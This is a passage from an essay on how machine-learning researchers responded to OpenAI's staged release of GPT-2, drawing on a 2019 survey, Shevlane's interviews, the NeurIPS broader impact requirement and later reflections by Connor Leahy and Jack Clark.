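The trained model, the main thing OpenAI was withholding, came last. Only 22 per cent of respondents said that researchers must always share it, compared with 84 per cent for a high-level description of the methods. This fits the field's history, in which publishing papers openly was a settled principle, while releasing weights was closer to a habit. Most respondents left some room for exceptions, but an average of about 3.5 is far from indifference, and a researcher who wanted a very strong reason for withholding could easily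 have found OpenAI's too weak.

The samples are small, and the figure of 22 per cent, from a sample of 143, amounts to only about 30 researchers. People in industry gave trained models a lower score than academics did, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups in what they wanted shared. The gap between regions was wider. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave the trained model an average score of 4.04, compared with 3.16 among those who took theirs in North America.

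Researchers who wanted AI safety to have a higher priority were more likely to favour review before publication, but they were not noticeably less keen on sharing. Respondents also took the danger OpenAI had named seriously. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the importance of preventing AI from spreading fake and harmful content online at 2.47, between "somewhat" and "very" important.

They also trusted OpenAI somewhat. The survey asked how much they trusted various organisations to develop advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal. OpenAI averaged 1.50, the highest of the ten companies listed, although its lead over Microsoft, at 1.43, was too small to mean much. Scientific associations averaged 2.12. Seven months of criticism had evidently not made OpenAI less trusted than its rivals, though it may have been more trusted before.

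Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about publication only once, and there was no earlier survey with the same questions, so nobody can tell whether attitudes had changed. They recommend that later studies follow the same people over time. They do compare one answer with a survey from 2016, in which 47 per cent of researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority. In 2019, 68 per cent did. But AI safety was defined differently in the two surveys, and researchers can want more research on safety without wanting companies to withhold weights.

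The sample may also have leaned towards openness. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80 per cent against 68 per cent) and less likely to be prominent. If non-respondents were more accepting of withholding models, the survey understates how many researchers would have tolerated it.

Shevlane cites a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which 36 per cent found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of all-out nuclear war. This result does not measure views on release, since someone who agrees might want companies to keep their model weights private or might want as many people as possible to study them. It is also not comparable with the figures from 2019.

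### Why researchers opposed staged release

Shevlane's interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many held them. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most of them about an hour long. He met some at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to researchers who had recently published papers. The vast majority of those he emailed never replied, and he thinks those who did were probably more interested than most in AI risk or in publishing. A few turned him down because they did not think about such matters and preferred to get on with their research. That attitude may have been common, but it is hard to record in a study of this kind.

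Some interviewees seemed to see him almost as a journalist and became defensive, usually about the existing way of publishing. He supplemented the interviews with thousands of tweets. There were only five more interviews than people, so few can have spoken to him twice, and the study is no better than the survey for tracking individual opinions over time. He found four ideas about science and society that researchers used to argue against staged release.

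One view was that scientists produce knowledge and that knowledge is good for society. Shevlane asked Heydan, the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, what Heydan would do with a model that seemed likely to do more harm than good. Heydan could not think of such a case, and added that even pioneers of nuclear physics such as Einstein and Feynman felt that their work had been good for the world. These are poor examples, because Einstein later called his letter recommending an American bomb the "one great mistake in my life", and Feynman became depressed after Hiroshima.

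A trained model is a tool as well as a piece of knowledge, and people can use it without understanding how it works. Bellamy, the postdoctoral researcher who wanted wider access to GPT-2, described the inside of a model as usually a "huge array of numbers that's not interpretable". In one count that Shevlane cites, only about 10 of the 1,449 submissions to a leading conference in 2019 were about interpreting models. Shevlane also asked a few researchers how much AI research could be relevant to surveillance, even remotely. One answered, "in principle, all of it, probably", and another put it at more than half. Researchers have learned a good deal from GPT-2's weights, so it is fair to call them knowledge, but that does not settle whether to publish the weights of a model that people could also misuse.

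Other researchers argued that society, not science, determines what a technology does. Noel, a professor who also worked for a large technology company, said that even a pen could stab someone in the eye. When Shevlane asked whether a bomb was better suited to harm than a pen, Noel said no, because a pen's effect depends on things like how many people can read and write. Elliot, a doctoral student in Canada, was gloomier: "I know that everything I do is going to be pretty harmful." Elliot carried on anyway because somebody else would otherwise do the work.

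Some of the Salesforce researchers behind CTRL made this argument in an academic paper. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, well above other estimates of around $43,000, while adapting Google's BERT to a question-answering test cost only $3. Because adapting a model is so cheap, they argued, its later users do much to decide what it is for, and its makers should not be the main target of governance. OpenAI's experience with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, partly supports them. OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP in 2021, and outsiders soon used the model to steer programs that generate pictures. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, admitted that this use had not been high on the company's list.

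Robin drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in costs. If few groups can afford to train a model and almost anyone can adapt it, a laboratory that uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them. This is a good answer for a model that is very expensive to train, but a weaker one for GPT-2, which two master's students rebuilt with donated computing.

A third group was more worried about public reaction harming AI research than about AI's effects on society. The field might lose funding if the public expected too much and was disappointed, or if frightening stories alarmed people. One researcher compared overstating a system's abilities to running up credit card debt that has to be repaid in public trust. Tyler, a doctoral student at Cambridge, said that researchers talk about risk differently among themselves than in public.

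Shevlane points out that researchers are happy to teach the public that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, but find it much more controversial to say that rapid progress is a source of risk. If the danger is real, people outside the field need to hear of it early enough to prepare, and researchers who stayed silent would protect themselves at the public's expense. A researcher could also dislike the publicity and still approve of the decision. One tweeted that OpenAI had been right not to release the larger model, but had explained its reasons in the wrong way and to the wrong audience, the media.

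Salesforce was the example of the remaining idea, that society should take part in the decision. In its paper on CTRL, it presented the Partnership on AI's review as drawing on "a broad set of values from across society". Someone at the Partnership told Shevlane that only its staff had been involved and that they had not consulted its member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, signed confidentiality agreements and made no recommendation. When they saw a draft of the paper, they asked Salesforce to make their role clearer. Salesforce worked out its answers in private and would not show them to Shevlane, who calls the engagement with society "theatrical rather than substantive". That seems right about Salesforce, but it is a weak argument against consulting the public, which neither Salesforce nor OpenAI had done.

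Academics disagreed with one another. Samwell, a researcher at a large academic laboratory, rejected the popular argument that open access to a dangerous model helps people find defences. Samwell said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons, and that to claim otherwise about AI was "motivated reasoning". With a sample like this one, a count of the interviewees on each side would mean little.

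### The impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS went further than many of its authors wanted by requiring everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its broader impact, "including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". The organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors received little official guidance on how to write it, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

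Reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone, but they could flag any paper that raised ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews, thirteen in all, went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove a problematic dataset.

Thirteen is tiny beside the nearly 2,000 papers that NeurIPS accepted. Still, the field's leading conference had turned down technically good research on ethical grounds, less than two years after researchers had mocked OpenAI for withholding its own. The cases differed somewhat, because the conference was refusing to endorse a paper, and its authors could still put the paper and any code or weights online.

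Many researchers complained that the vast majority of papers had no ethical significance, or none specific to the paper. Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year, about writing a broader impact statement. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, they showed "nonchalance" and saw the statement as a "burden". Most spent less than two hours on it.

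*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference. Authors often wrote about well-established topics such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, and tended to discuss benefits more than harms. The analysis acknowledges that it would be unfair to judge the whole idea on these results, because this was the first year and authors had few examples to follow. The organisers changed the requirement for 2021, introducing a checklist that asked authors whether they had considered potential negative effects on society. Shevlane, who had helped to write a guide to the original statements, thinks that most of them were poor and that the organisers "watered down" the requirement.

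Writing about harm does not oblige authors to withhold anything, and they could describe an alarming misuse in the statement and publish the weights the same day. NeurIPS had begun pressing authors to publish their code only a year earlier, so its organisers, like the survey's respondents, evidently saw no conflict between openness and attention to harm. The organisers justified the requirement by the field's growing influence on society, which would have been a reason even without GPT-2. The statements are weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds, because they show only that researchers would spend an hour or two on the subject when a conference required it.

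### Connor Leahy and Jack Clark

Individuals' opinions are easier to trace. When Connor Leahy announced in June 2019 that he would publish his copy of GPT-2, he saw OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information" out of greed. He also told Shevlane that the mystery around the model had made it "much cooler" to copy. After a call with OpenAI's staff, he no longer suspected OpenAI of greed, but he still wanted to publish.

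Buck, the safety researcher, then persuaded Leahy to hold the model back, but Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He had changed his mind about how researchers should treat one another. He now thought that if someone was unsure how dangerous a new system was and wanted to take time over it, colleagues should offer help instead of ridicule. He called putting everything online as soon as it was ready, and making fun of people who did not, "probably one of the worst systems that I can imagine".

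Leahy therefore came to accept delay as a general practice without deciding that GPT-2 was dangerous. Having little to lose by delaying made this easier. His copy scored a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, where lower is better and OpenAI's model scored 8.6, and he described his decision as mostly symbolic. He did not advocate permanent secrecy at that point, and the following year he helped to found EleutherAI, which later published the weights of its own language models.

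Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team and tried to persuade Leahy, moved towards the critics. In his newsletter (*Import AI 375*), Clark (2024) recalls that the release strategy was "extremely unpopular" and reviews what OpenAI got wrong. He writes that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was by people who filled the internet with low-grade text to make money, with no particular wish to deceive.

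Clark traces part of the error to OpenAI's habit of asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few organisations had OpenAI's skill, and abuse became common only after chatbots and similar products had made models very easy to use. If most potential abusers needed a simple interface, they could have done little with raw weights on a code-sharing site, so delaying the weights' publication by a few months in 2019 prevented little harm.

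He also concedes most of what the EFF said about evidence. OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify including each misuse on its list, he writes, which made its reasoning harder for others to trust. Its comparison of synthetic and real news articles was helpful, but OpenAI had no similar experiment to support its warning that people would use the model to impersonate others.

Clark suspects that the slow release backfired by prompting researchers, who saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct it, to build and publish models like GPT-2. He thinks fewer would have done so if OpenAI had released the original. Some cases fit his account. Leahy was attracted by the mystery, and both the Grover team and the Brown students started building because they could not get the access they wanted. But chip makers had their own reasons to help people train such models, so some would have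 appeared anyway. Even if other groups had made fewer copies, spammers would not have had less access, because a full release in February would have made GPT-2 itself available to everyone at once.

He mainly draws a lesson for policy, and does not quite say that OpenAI should have published everything on the first day. The lesson is that people who can imagine a danger are bad at predicting when it will arrive and how severe it will be. This had made him wary of proposals such as requiring a licence to develop AI. That conclusion suits Anthropic, where he worked by then, since it would have needed such a licence. But his admissions about his own forecasts are awkward for him, which makes them more credible. He still fully supports one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor how AI spreads and what it can do. He was writing in June 2024, and much more capable models have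 appeared since.

Sam Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in 2026, making him the second leading figure from OpenAI to become less convinced that it was warranted. Among the outsiders, Howard moved the other way, from indecision to approval, within a week of the announcement, while Hugh Zhang's correction did not change the essay's conclusion. The objections by Anima Anandkumar and Zachary Lipton date from the first weeks of the dispute, so they don't show what either thinks now.

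### Use without approval

Researchers did get used to closed models, as shown by how heavily recent software engineering and biomedical papers use them. Academic work on GPT-3 began almost as soon as OpenAI offered access through its API. Shevlane observes that the API removed a cause of much of the anger over GPT-2, because researchers could now study a model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy.

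A field's habits can also change because new people join it, without anybody changing their mind. A third of the respondents to the 2019 survey were doctoral students, and most of them will have finished long ago. Students who started after GPT-3 came out have never been able to expect to download the best language model. If they find closed models normal, a new survey would show a shift in opinion even if every critic from 2019 still felt the same. Researchers would have to survey the same people again to find out whether individuals had changed their minds.

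Many researchers who depend on closed models still object to them, as the complaints over the withdrawal of Codex showed. Under a 2026 proposal by Michaelov and colleagues, reviewers could reject some papers for relying on a closed model. This is stricter than what most critics of GPT-2's withholding demanded, because it would put the burden on researchers who use a closed model as well as on the company that keeps it closed.
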